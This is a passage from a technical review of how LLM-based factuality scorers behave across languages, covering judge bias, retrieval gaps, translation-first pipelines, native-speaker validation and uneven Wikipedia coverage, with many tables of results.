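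The 70% with some comparison overstates how much validation there is, because some comparisons don't cover every language. For example, one team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Also, 15 of the 33 papers relied on a single family of judge models, so a weakness of that family in one language could affect every score. The review's search ended in November 2025 and covered one archive of papers, so it may have missed better practice elsewhere.

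### Accepting true statements and rejecting false ones

A judge can recognize true claims equally well in two languages but accept many more false claims in one of them. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models accept true claims and reject false ones, using 500 Wikidata facts in English, Portuguese and six other European and East Asian languages. They made four false versions of each fact by replacing its subject or its object with a random item or a related one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the statements as sentences in each language, and the five models marked each sentence true, false or unsure.

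The share of true sentences that a model accepts corresponds to *s*, and the share of false ones that it accepts corresponds to *f*. The table averages *f* over the four kinds of false statement and leaves out "unsure" answers. The last column applies the scoring equation to an imaginary text in which 80% of the claims are true:

| Model | *s* and *f* in English | *s* and *f* in Korean | Score of the same text in English and Korean (%) |
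|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81, 0.27 | 0.88, 0.70 | 70, 85 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.79, 0.25 | 0.76, 0.44 | 68, 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75, 0.16 | 0.67, 0.16 | 64, 57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.61, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.10 | 52, 34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.72, 0.14 | 0.27, 0.05 | 60, 23 |

Llama accepts most Korean statements whether they are true or false, so it would score the Korean text 15 points above the English one. Qwen3 14B rejects most of them and would score it 37 points lower. The choice of judge can therefore reverse a gap between languages, and a weak judge won't necessarily lower the score in the weaker language.

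With Mistral, the scores are almost equal, but the Korean score is less informative. The difference *s* − *f* is 0.55 in English and 0.32 in Korean, so a true difference of 20 points between two models would appear as 11 points in English and 6 in Korean.

This problem is hard to see in ordinary multilingual exam scores. Llama scored 56% in German and 51% in Korean on a translated version of MMLU, but it accepted 47% of the false German statements and 70% of the false Korean ones. On a smaller Arabic set, it accepted 86% of the true statements and 72% of the false ones. Llama doesn't officially support Korean, Japanese or Arabic, which may explain part of its weakness. Mistral Nemo had a milder form of the same problem, even though its makers claim support for Korean and Japanese.

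The models judged these statements from memory, so the *s* and *f* values don't transfer directly to a FActScore pipeline in which the judge reads the relevant evidence. They are most relevant when retrieval fails and the judge relies on its own associations. Many of the false statements contain absurd substitutions, unlike typical errors in biographies. Surprisingly, the models rejected the related substitutions at least as well as the random ones in 59 of 80 comparisons. Gemini wrote the sentences, so its own results may be inflated.

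### Retrieval and verification in African languages

*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on languages with much less text. Its health data consist of 93 World Health Organization documents and 848 claims in English and ten African languages. People wrote the claims in English, and native speakers translated them. Each claim is supported, refuted or left unsettled by its document.

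One test resembles the retrieval step in FActScore. A search program receives a claim and the document it belongs to, and ranks the document's sentences. The measure, nDCG@3, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the sentences with the evidence are near the top of the first three. The best program for African languages, AfriE5, scored 0.74 in English and averaged 0.41 in the African languages, ranging from 0.29 in Yoruba to 0.53 in Swahili. A pipeline that misses the evidence this much more often will probably reject more true claims. FActScore is less likely to miss it, though, because it retrieves five longer passages.

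Part of the drop may come from how Azime and colleagues made the data. BM25, a program that matches words, also fell from 0.78 in English to an average of 0.38 in the African languages. The English claims probably share words with the documents their writers were reading. People then translated the claims and documents separately, and may have chosen different words for the same thing. On a second set of claims, which people wrote in the African languages from local documents, BM25 averaged 0.54, and in Shona it reached 0.80, above the English 0.75. Those claims differ between languages, so the comparison is less direct, but it suggests that retrieval in African languages isn't always as poor as in the health data.

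The verification test most closely resembles judging an atomic claim against a passage. The model receives the claim, the document and, in one version, the sentences that contain the evidence. The test's three-way choice is somewhat harder than FActScore's two-way choice, which would combine "refuted" and "not enough information" into "unsupported".

Without examples or training, AfriqueQwen-14B got about 33% right on the health claims, no better than guessing. It did no better in English, so the failure can't be due to the African languages. With three solved examples in the prompt, its best average across the African languages rose to 77%, so it had apparently failed to follow the task earlier.

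After a small amount of training and with the evidence sentences supplied, the same model judged 65% of the English claims correctly. Its accuracy was between 61% and 66% in eight of the African languages, but only 47% in Wolof and 45% in Twi. These two languages have the least text in MADLAD, a large multilingual web collection, with 5 megabytes for Wolof and 25 for Twi. The next smallest, Oromo, has 88. Since the claims are the same in every language, the difference must come from the judge or the quality of the translations. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between rejecting true claims and accepting false ones, so the extra errors in Twi could lower or raise a factuality score.

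GPT-5.2 did much better than the open models, so these scores are a poor guide to how well stronger judges would do. English still had the highest scores overall.

### Translating the claims into English

If judges work best in English, translating the claims first may help. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested this with two small models and 190 online claims per language. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-checker's article, from which GPT-4o mini had removed sentences that gave away the verdict. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

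| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0 | 58.4 |
| German | 70.5 | 63.7 |
| Greek | 24.7 | 46.8 |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Romanian | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5 | 42.6 |

Only the comparisons before and after translation hold the facts constant. Translation raised Llama's accuracy by 39 points in Greek and 33 in Romanian, and Qwen's by 4 points in Greek and 8 in Romanian. This supports translating before judging when the judge is weak in the original language, though the benefit depends heavily on the model. The English and German rows contain different claims, so the remaining gap with English isn't necessarily caused by translation.

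The task involves a claim and evidence, as in FActScore, but Shah counted an answer as correct only if it was "refuted". A model that answered "not enough evidence" to a false Greek claim would be marked wrong here, whereas FActScore would correctly count the claim as unsupported. Llama's low accuracy in Greek is therefore weak evidence that it accepts many false claims. The results also can't be used to measure how often a judge accepts true claims, because about 82% of the claims are labeled "refuted" and none is labeled "supported". The paper describes scoring only the refuted claims, but its percentages match counts out of all 190, so it is unclear how Shah treated the others.

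Shah then damaged the articles. Deleting 40% of the sentences most similar to the claim lowered Llama's English accuracy from 80% to 56%. A thin reference page or poor retrieval might have a similar effect. Altering key details in 70% of those sentences lowered it to 17%. For Llama, the results with altered articles contradict Shah's conclusion that the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages widens as the damage gets worse. The gap between English and Romanian was 62 points with intact evidence, but it could be at most 17 points once English accuracy fell to 17%.

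## Checking each step of the pipeline against native speakers

Translated statements can't fully show how a scorer handles text that a model wrote in Spanish or Bengali, so someone who reads the language has to check the claims. Vu and colleagues compared most steps of the automatic pipeline with human judgments and tested retrieval separately. They hired two native speakers each of Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, to represent high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

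### The annotators' labels

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 each generated 100 biographies per language. Vu and colleagues had first tried the models from the 2023 English study, but those models' non-English biographies weren't good enough, particularly in the low-resource language. After a qualification test and an hour of training, the annotators marked each claim as supported or unsupported, following the 2023 English guidelines.

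Agreement between the two annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.80 in Spanish, 0.73 in Arabic and 0.80 in Bengali. Given the share of claims they accepted, this means they gave the same verdict on about nine in ten claims in each language. The Bengali labels therefore seem as reliable as the Spanish ones, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain why judges do worse in Bengali.

Some labels are still wrong. One annotator rejected the claim that the footballer Tekke moved to European football in 2006, although his page gives the date of his transfer to Zenit Saint Petersburg. Such errors matter most when almost all the claims are true, because wrongly rejected claims can then make up a large share of those labelled false.

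### Extraction

Vu and colleagues checked the claims that three models extracted from between 175 and 192 sentences per language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked from a few examples in the prompt. Gemma, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, had additional training on 42,000 translated sentences with their claims. The errors fell into six types:

- The claim is too fragmentary to check, such as "He played".
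- The claim needs splitting, such as "He played for Real Madrid in 2010" with no separate claims for the club and the year.
- The claim has no basis in the sentence, such as one that names Real Betis where the text has Real Madrid.
- The claim repeats another one.
- The claims leave out a detail, such as the year.
- The claim contains a grammar, spelling or coherence error.

| Extractor | Language | Needs splitting | No basis | Duplicate | Missing detail | Other two types | Errors per sentence |
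|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Spanish | 24 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | Arabic | 22 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | Bengali | 36 | 19 | 12 | 24 | 11 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, trained | Spanish | 35 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, trained | Arabic | 20 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, trained | Bengali | 22 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | Spanish | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.08 |
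| GPT-4 | Arabic | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | Bengali | 9 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5 made more than twice as many errors per sentence in Bengali as in Spanish. GPT-4's error rate was also higher in Bengali, but the increase was from 15 errors to 24, which could be chance. After training, Gemma made about as many errors as GPT-3.5 in Spanish and far fewer in Bengali, so a small model can extract claims roughly equally well in all three languages. Gemma still made more errors than GPT-4 in each language.

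These errors change the score less than you might expect from their number, because they can offset each other. A claim with no basis in the text is probably false, so it lowers the score for something the subject model never wrote. A claim that has lost its date is easier to support and may raise the score. If a sentence yields about three claims, GPT-3.5's 19 baseless Bengali claims are roughly 4% of the total and would lower a score of 72% by at most 3 points. With GPT-4 as the extractor, the effect would be well under a point.

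### Retrieval

The retrieval test used translations instead of native text. Vu and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the claims and pages from the 2023 study into eight languages, then searched each page for the five passages closest to each claim. They measured recall, which they define in an earlier version of the paper as the share of the passages chosen by the original English search that the new search also found. Two of the search programs compared embeddings, and BM25 matched words.

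| Language | Recall, two embedding programs (%) | Recall, BM25 (%) | English top passage found by embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.7, 65.8 | 67.0 | 86 |
| Spanish | 66.1, 63.8 | 66.3 | 85 |
| Chinese | 64.7, 63.8 | 59.3 | 83 |
| Arabic | 63.4, 60.9 | 62.8 | 81 |
| Hindi | 61.5, 61.4 | 64.7 | 78 |
| Bengali | 51.2, 54.7 | 61.8 | 52 |

Even in English, recall is about two thirds, because the search programs differ from the original one. In Bengali, recall is 11 to 17 points lower than in English with embedding search and 5 points lower with BM25. BM25 does worst in Chinese, possibly because Chinese is written without spaces between words. Recall measures overlap with the English search, so it can't show whether either set of passages contains the evidence.

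A second experiment shows how much poor retrieval lowers the score. With 8 passages from the person's page, a Gemini judge accepted 73% of the claims in GPT-4's Spanish biographies and 53% in its Bengali ones. With 20 passages from the same pages, it accepted 77% and 64%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 14, and the judge accepted hardly any more false claims. The Bengali pages in the study have 13 passages on average, so with 20 the judge would usually see the whole page. About 6 of the 20 points therefore came from passages the search had missed.

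### The same biographies under four judges

To compare judges, Vu and colleagues had GPT-4 extract all the claims, so that every judge received the same list. Gemini's scores were lower than the native speakers' in every language, and GPT-4's were higher. GPT-3.5 overestimated the Spanish and Arabic scores but came close in Bengali. Mistral, which judged the claims in the two larger biography studies, came close in Spanish and Arabic but scored the Bengali texts much too low. Agreement with the native speakers on individual claims fell from Spanish to Bengali for every judge except Gemini, and it fell most for GPT-3.5 and Mistral. GPT-3.5's Bengali score must therefore be nearly correct partly because its errors cancel out.

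The paper gives exact figures for a smaller set of 32 biographies per language. These are the scores for the ones by GPT-4, with one Wikipedia page per person as the reference source:

| Judge | Spanish (%) | Arabic (%) | Bengali (%) | Spanish minus Bengali (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 88.4 | 81.5 | 60.2 | 28.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.4 | 78.5 | 59.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.9 | 88.9 | 71.1 | 19.8 |
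| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 53.0 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 0.0 |

The measured gap in precision between Spanish and Bengali ranges from 0 to 25 points for the same texts, depending on the judge. Native speakers who check claims against the pages find a gap, but GPT-4 misses it because it accepts 31 points more of the Bengali claims than they do. GPT-4 still comes close to the true precision, which native speakers with web access put at about 97% in both languages.

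GPT-4's apparent decline in Bengali also depends on which labels are used as the standard. Vu and colleagues found that its verdicts on Gemini's biographies matched the web-based labels about 86% of the time in all three languages. But these texts are 97% true, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 97% of the time, and GPT-4's score is weak evidence that it is the best judge.

### When a judge relies on its memory

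Vu and colleagues examined 180 cases in which GPT-4's verdict differed from the native speakers', 60 per language, and 180 more for Gemini. They read the full Wikipedia page each time to find the cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | GPT-4 as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted a true claim that isn't on the page | 100 | 35 |
| Judge accepted a claim with no support on the page or elsewhere | 23 | 6 |
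| Judge misread or overlooked a retrieved passage | 9 | 33 |
| Search missed the right passage | 9 | 33 |
| Evidence was in a table that the software had dropped | 8 | 32 |
| Debatable claims and other causes | 31 | 41 |

The first two rows cover cases where the judge must have relied on something other than the page. These cases make up 68% of GPT-4's disagreements and 23% of Gemini's. The paper's figure of 73% for GPT-4 also includes the misreadings. For example, GPT-4 accepted that Trygve Lie tried to promote peace, which is true but absent from his Spanish page. It also accepted that the actor Surya Saputra's films had won praise abroad, a claim for which Vu and colleagues found no real evidence. There were 39 such cases out of 60 in Spanish and 44 in Bengali, a difference that could be due to chance.

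This habit can hide a model's errors. Suppose the Bengali biography of Anwara Sen gave 1998 as the year of her death. Her three-line Bengali page doesn't mention her death, so a judge that relies only on the page would reject the claim. A judge built on the same model that wrote the biography may rely on the same wrong year and accept it. Her English page gives 1994, so a judge would probably catch the same mistake in English.

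The effect on the acceptance rate of false claims, *f*, depends on how often the page is silent. Let *u* be the share of false claims that the page doesn't address, *g* the judge's acceptance rate for those, and *h* its acceptance rate for claims that the page contradicts. Then

$$f=u\,g+(1-u)\,h$$

With invented values of 0.6 for *g* and 0.05 for *h*, *f* is about 0.22 for a full page that doesn't address 30% of the false claims, and 0.49 for a thin page that doesn't address 80% of them. For a text with a true precision of 0.70, this increase in *f* would raise the score by about 8 points in the language where a reader expects the score to be too low. The judge also relies on memory to accept true claims that the thin page omits, so *s* rises as well.

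The study's figures allow a rough check. If *a* is the share of verdicts that match the web-based labels, then

$$f=\frac12\left(1-\frac{a-m}{1-p}\right)$$

For GPT-4 judging Gemini's Spanish texts, *a* is 0.862, *m* is 0.782 and *p* is 0.827, so *f* is 0.27. The same calculation for every judge gives the percentage of false claims accepted, in the order Spanish, Arabic, Bengali:

| Judge | In Gemini's biographies | In GPT-4's biographies |
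|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27, 20, 17 | 63, 51, 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51, 33, 33 | 70, 50, 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 33, 23, 21 | 57, 37, 60 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 18, 14, 4 | 28, 21, 8 |

GPT-4 accepted more than half of its own false claims but only about a fifth of Gemini's. This alone is not strong evidence of shared mistakes, because Mistral, from a different company, also accepted far more of GPT-4's false claims than of Gemini's. GPT-4's errors may simply be more plausible, or annotators may have mislabelled some true claims as false. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 10 to 17 points larger for GPT-4 than for Mistral, and shared knowledge could explain that difference. The sample is too small to establish this, because only about 2.5% of the claims in GPT-4's Bengali texts count as false, probably fewer than 40 in all, and a few wrong labels would change the percentages a lot.

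The problem is worse without the Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 then accepted more than 90% of its own false claims in every language, and Gemini accepted between 81% and 92% of those same claims. A judge from another company is therefore poor protection when the evidence is missing, perhaps because the companies train their models on much of the same web text. Gemini's biographies contained more false claims, but these were easier to catch.

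### Translating into English first

Vu and colleagues also translated the claims and the Wikipedia pages into English before retrieval and judging. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts on Gemini's biographies matched the web-based labels, before and after translation:

| Judge | Spanish (%) | Arabic (%) | Bengali (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.9 → 78.2 | 73.4 → 81.6 | 55.6 → 73.3 |
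| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 → 81.7 | 79.5 → 82.6 | 65.2 → 79.6 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 74.3 → 69.0 | 77.9 → 76.3 | 60.6 → 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 86.2 → 84.9 | 85.9 → 84.1 | 86.0 → 84.0 |

Translation helped the weaker judges a great deal in Bengali and almost not at all in Spanish. Mistral's acceptance rate for true Bengali claims rose from about 50% to 71%, while its rate for false ones fell slightly, so it was judging more accurately and not just accepting more claims. GPT-4 lost a point or two in each language, which suggests that translation errors outweighed any benefit to a judge that already handled the original text well.

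The effect of translation on the measured gap therefore depends on the judge. For GPT-4's biographies, translation narrowed the gap between Spanish and Bengali from 25 points to 12 with Mistral as the judge, but widened it from 0 to 8 with GPT-4 as the judge. The translate-first pipeline of Shafayat and colleagues used Mistral, so translation probably made its comparisons between languages fairer.

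Part of the benefit comes from searching in English. In a separate comparison with page-based labels, Gemini's accuracy on its own Bengali biographies rose from 72% to 80% when translation came before the search. It was 70% when the search ran in Bengali and translation came afterwards. On GPT-4's Bengali biographies, translating first brought no gain.

### What the study can't settle

The native-speaker data contains no English biographies, so the results can show that a judge treats Bengali differently from Spanish, but not how much of a gap to English comes from scoring. The three languages also differ in script, region and the people selected, so the amount of available text is only one possible reason for the differences between them. Vu and colleagues ran each experiment once, with models from 2024 or earlier. Judge models in 2026 can process a whole Wikipedia page at once, which should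 remove most of the retrieval errors but not errors from relying on memory.

### Newer checks

Song and colleagues tested extraction more recently. Native speakers of French, Chinese and Azerbaijani checked and revised English claims for 100 Wikipedia sentences in each language, and annotators did the same for 300 English sentences. GPT-5.1 then extracted claims with five methods. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of extracted claims that match a human claim with the share of human claims that the method found.

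| Method | English | French | Chinese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's | 52.9 | 57.9 | 52.5 | 54.0 |
| Claimify's | 75.2 | 78.1 | 71.1 | 70.5 |

The choice of method matters more here than the language. Azerbaijani does slightly better than English with FActScore's method but 5 points worse with Claimify's. The comparison favours Claimify, because the annotators started from drafts that a version of it had produced. If annotators left good-looking drafts unchanged, that could also have hidden differences between languages. The sentences also come from human-written encyclopedia articles, not model output.

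*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) asked one native speaker per language to rate claims that a model had written from data tables. The raters approved 87% in English, 91% in Chinese and 88% in Spanish, but 66% in Hindi. The Hindi figure is based on 49 claims and would be about 79% without some minor complaints that the researchers later dismissed. Writing a claim from a table differs from extracting a claim, though both require a model to write clear, checkable sentences in Hindi.

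Checks by native speakers are also more common in some regions than others. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that about half of the datasets in Central and South Asia had native annotators, the highest share of any region, while the Americas had the lowest. Many datasets don't document who annotated them. *MUCH* (2025) automatically labels claims from model answers in English, French, Spanish and German, with some manual checks. Those checks showed that verifying an unexpected answer sometimes requires pages other than the one linked to the question.

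*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) reports factuality scores for long descriptions of rivers, natural disasters and cars that a newer model, GPT-5, wrote in English and Chinese. In English, the scores were 0.55 for rivers, 0.66 for disasters and 0.67 for cars; in Chinese, they were 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42. The Chinese set includes only subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page, and different small models judged the English and Chinese texts.

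No native speakers checked these texts. Instead, Braslavski and colleagues translated the human-labelled English claims and pages from 2023 into Chinese and ran their Chinese pipeline on them. The pipeline gave 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human labels. This 7.8-point error would explain between a third and a half of GPT-5's gap if it carried over unchanged and the English pipeline had no error of its own, which the researchers did not report testing.

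Adding pages from a Wikipedia search to the evidence also lowered GPT-5's Chinese score for disasters, from 0.40 to 0.18. Extra pages can't make a supported claim unsupported, so they must have displaced useful passages from the five that the judge received, or the judge must have missed the useful passages among irrelevant ones.

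## Changing the reference source while the text stays the same

Native speakers who check a biography against a Wikipedia page can mark a claim as supported only if the page contains it. To measure the effect of this limit, several teams have scored the same text against different sources. True precision *p* then stays fixed, so any change in the score comes from *s* and *f*, the shares of true and false claims that the scorer accepts.

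### English texts and foreign encyclopedias

Shafayat and colleagues took 157 of ChatGPT's human-labelled English biographies from the 2023 *FActScore* study and replaced the reference source, each person's English Wikipedia article, with the article from another language edition. GPT-3.5 first translated these articles into English, so the judge still read only English.

With the English articles as the reference, the average score was almost the same as the annotators'. It was too low with French, Spanish or German articles, and lower still with Bengali, Korean, Chinese or Arabic ones. Using a single edition in an Asian language lowered the score by more than 20 points, even though the texts being scored were the same. Annotators had accepted roughly 60% of the claims, so the score fell by about a third or more. The ranking of the editions is less certain, because each edition has articles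 about only some of the 157 people.

The error shrank roughly in a straight line as the articles got longer. Rearranging the equation for the measured score shows why length should help:

$$p-m=(1-s)\,p-f\,(1-p)$$

If the judge accepts few false claims, the error is mostly the share of claims that are true but missing from the article. A longer article omits fewer true claims.

For a second test, Shafayat and colleagues picked 100 people per language with especially long articles in that language's edition. They generated an English biography of each person and scored it against both the local and the English article. The linear trend continued, but even these local articles were much shorter than the English ones about the same people. After translation, they averaged 866 words against 5,003 in Swahili, 1,521 against 5,144 in Korean, 2,772 against 5,830 in Bengali and 3,519 against 5,724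 in German.

Combining editions worked better than using one, since one edition often contains what another omits. Pooling the Asian-language articles brought the error down to 20 points, close to that of a single European edition. Pooling the European articles left almost no error, as did pooling every edition except English.

The near-zero errors probably make the pools look slightly better than they are. The annotators' labels record what English Wikipedia supports, so a pool scores better if it resembles the English article, and a correct detail found only in Korean would count as a mistake. A larger pool also gives the judge more chances to accept false claims, and these errors can offset the true claims it still misses. Shafayat and colleagues did not account for contradictions between articles, and pooling can't help when a person has only one short article in one language.

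### How much Wikipedia's editions share

Chataigner and colleagues scored Wikipedia's own summaries of their 485 famous people as if a model had written them. They took the summaries from each language edition, had GPT-4o mini translate them into English and checked them against English Wikipedia. Even the English summaries, checked against themselves, typically scored only 90% to 100%. The source contained every statement in them, so the pipeline failed to confirm up to a tenth of the claims.

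Summaries from the other editions scored much lower. A Thai statement without English support may be wrong or badly translated, but it may also be a correct detail that English Wikipedia omits. The test is also unsuitable for judging Thai Wikipedia as a reference, because it measures how much of the Thai summary appears in English, whereas a scorer using the Thai page needs that page to cover what the model writes. A three-sentence page translated from English would score close to 100% but be almost useless as a reference.

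Wikipedia's language editions differ because separate communities write and update them. Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, trace conflicts between tables on the same subject to this independence. The same claim can therefore match one edition and contradict another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WikiGap*, argue that English Wikipedia doesn't contain everything in the smaller editions, contrary to common belief. They cite an earlier analysis in which only the Russian edition mentioned Apple CEO Tim Cook's association with the Russia-Ukraine war.

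In *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared pages from two smaller editions with their counterparts in larger ones, Cantonese with Mandarin and Bavarian with German. Only about 5% of the Cantonese pages and 4% of the Bavarian ones were longer than their counterparts in both the introduction and the full text. Among the longer pages that the annotators inspected, 27% of the Cantonese ones and 53% of the Bavarian ones were near-translations of the larger edition.

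Annotators used the pages with content of their own to write 472 questions about facts missing from the Mandarin or German introduction. One question is about the origin of the name of the Hiatamadl, an Alpine folk dance, which the Bavarian page traces to a song. For 68% of the Cantonese questions and 56% of the Bavarian ones, a quick text search didn't find the answer anywhere on the full Mandarin or German page either. A scorer with only the larger edition as its source would reject a correct answer to any of these questions. The 5% and 4% probably underestimate how many local pages have something to add, because a short page can also contain a unique fact. Still, the larger edition usually has the fuller page.

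*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined the same imbalance by starting from facts in Wikidata. A program searched for each fact on its subject's page in 316 Wikipedia editions, using copies from November 2025. Five editions contain 63% of the evidence it found, and the smallest 200 together contain less than 3%. Where the subject had a page, the program found evidence 79% of the time in high-resource languages and 36% of the time in low-resource ones.

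Part of that difference comes from the program. Shen and colleagues estimate that it misses 17% of the evidence in the best-resourced group of languages and 36% in the weakest. If these are shares of the facts actually on the pages, the pages contain about 95% of the facts in the best-resourced group (0.79/0.83) and 56% in the weakest (0.36/0.64). The remaining difference of almost 40 points can carry over into factuality scores that use these pages as the reference.

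### One page, one encyclopedia or the whole web

None of these comparisons used texts that a model had written in a weaker language. Vu and colleagues had native speakers judge 32 Spanish, Arabic and Bengali biographies per model three times: against the person's page in that language, against the whole Wikipedia in that language and against anything on the web. These are the shares of claims they accepted:

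| Texts | One native page (%) | Whole native Wikipedia (%) | Web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 88.4 | 91.7 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 81.5 | 86.5 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 60.2 | 60.6 | 97.5 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0, Spanish | 75.4 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0, Arabic | 61.6 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0, Bengali | 57.5 | 60.1 | 81.8 |

Most of these figures appear twice in the paper, with slightly different values. For example, the other value for GPT-4's Bengali texts and one page is 61.2%.

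GPT-4's Spanish biographies look 27 or 28 points more accurate than its Bengali ones when each is checked against a single page, but the two sets are equally accurate when the same texts are checked against the web. Human annotators did the checking, so a weak automatic judge can't explain the gap. It appears because the Bengali pages lack well over a third of the claims in the Bengali biographies, and nearly all of those missing claims are true.

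Searching more of the same encyclopedia barely helps. For GPT-4, adding the rest of Wikipedia in the same language gains 3 points in Spanish, 5 in Arabic and less than half a point in Bengali. Even with a perfect judge, a scorer that uses only Bengali Wikipedia could therefore accept only about 62% of the true claims in GPT-4's Bengali biographies, compared with 94% for the Spanish equivalent.

Page length doesn't fully explain this. In the study, Bengali pages contain 277 facts on average and Spanish pages 392, while GPT-4's Bengali biographies contain only about 46 claims. The Bengali pages have about six times as many facts as the biographies but still lack two fifths of what the biographies state. Perhaps GPT-4 learned about these people mostly from English text, which emphasizes other details.

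The size of the effect also depends on which people the biographies describe. When native speakers checked each of GPT-4's biographies against one page, the gap between Spanish and Bengali was 28 points in the smaller set but only 11 in the larger one. Vu and colleagues chose the smaller set to cover particular kinds of fame, and it seems to include more people whose Bengali pages omit what GPT-4 writes. They had only the smaller set checked against the web.

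### Local and international figures

The smaller set contains people who are well known or little known, and whose fame is local or international. Local people are, for example, from Spain or South America for the Spanish texts and from the Arab world for the Arabic ones. For each group, Vu and colleagues compared labels based on the web with labels based on native Wikipedia and with labels based on English Wikipedia.

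For well-known local people, Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia each gave more accurate labels than English Wikipedia. English Wikipedia was better for little-known international figures in both languages, and for well-known international figures in Arabic. In Bengali, English Wikipedia was better for all four groups, especially international figures, but its labels were less accurate for local people than for international figures.

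No single edition is therefore fair to all the texts. Checking them all against English Wikipedia would raise the Bengali scores and lower those of Spanish biographies of local celebrities, while checking each text against the Wikipedia in its own language would do the reverse. A researcher who wants to compare languages could accept a claim if either edition supports it, though this would still be unfair to biographies of local people whom neither edition covers well.

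The groups are small, with about eight people each if Vu and colleagues divided them evenly. People of medium popularity can count as either well known or little known. For Bengali, "local" covers the whole Indic region, so it may include people from parts of India where few speak Bengali. That could be one reason the Bengali edition has no advantage for local figures.

### Giving an automatic judge more evidence

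Human checks with web access are too expensive for routine scoring, so Vu and colleagues also looked for better evidence for an automatic judge. The judge was always Gemini, and the starting point was eight passages from the native page. They tried three changes:

- The judge received 20 passages from the same page.
- GPT-4 wrote a question about each claim and then a text that answered it. The judge received this text along with the Wikipedia passages.
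- Gemini sent its own queries about each claim to Google Search and decided on the basis of the results.

These are the scores of GPT-4's biographies:

| Evidence | Spanish (%) | Arabic (%) | Bengali (%) | Spanish minus Bengali (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passages | 72.8 | 73.7 | 53.0 | 19.8 |
| 20 passages | 77.3 | 76.7 | 63.5 | 13.8 |
| Passages and GPT-4's text | 93.5 | 82.4 | 70.0 | 23.5 |
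| Google Search | 90.3 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 2.3 |
| Native speakers with the web | 97.3 | 90.5 | 97.5 | −0.2 |

Web search removes most of the false gap. GPT-4's text raises all three scores but widens the gap, because it raises the Spanish score much more than the Bengali one. Someone who looked only at the Spanish results might prefer GPT-4's text to Google, because its score of 93.5% is closer to the native speakers' figure than Google's 90.3%.

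With 20 passages, the Bengali score is slightly higher than the 60% or 61% of claims that native speakers found on the page. The judge must therefore be accepting some claims that the native speakers didn't find there. This, rather than better retrieval, may explain part of the improvement over eight passages.

GPT-4's biographies contain few false claims, so Gemini's better show how the extra evidence affects errors. The table gives the percentages of true and false claims that the judge accepted, calculated from the paper's error counts. A few differ by a point from the earlier estimates because of rounding.

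| Evidence | Spanish: true, false | Arabic: true, false | Bengali: true, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passages | 73, 18 | 75, 15 | 53, 3 |
| 20 passages | 77, 20 | 79, 18 | 63, 4 |
| Passages and GPT-4's text | 88, 33 | 84, 18 | 71, 7 |
| Google Search | 89, 45 | 88, 37 | 88, 19 |

With Google Search, the judge accepts 88% or 89% of the true claims in every language, as a fair comparison requires, but it also accepts far more false claims than before. In Spanish, the difference between its acceptance rates for true and false claims falls from 55 points to 44. The judge is therefore worse at telling them apart, even though its overall accuracy rises from 74% to 83% because most of the claims are true. In Bengali, the difference grows from 49 points to 69, so web search is a clear improvement.

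Using GPT-4's text as evidence is riskier when GPT-4 also wrote the biography, because the text can repeat the biography's mistakes. Consistent with this, the text raised the judge's acceptance of false claims from 30% to 79% in GPT-4's Spanish biographies, but only from 18% to 33% in Gemini's. Fewer than 3% of the claims in GPT-4's Spanish biographies are false, so the 79% is based on perhaps 70 claims. Vu and colleagues conclude that the benefits outweigh the added errors, which is true of overall accuracy, but evidence written by GPT-4 is a poor choice for comparing GPT-4 with other models.

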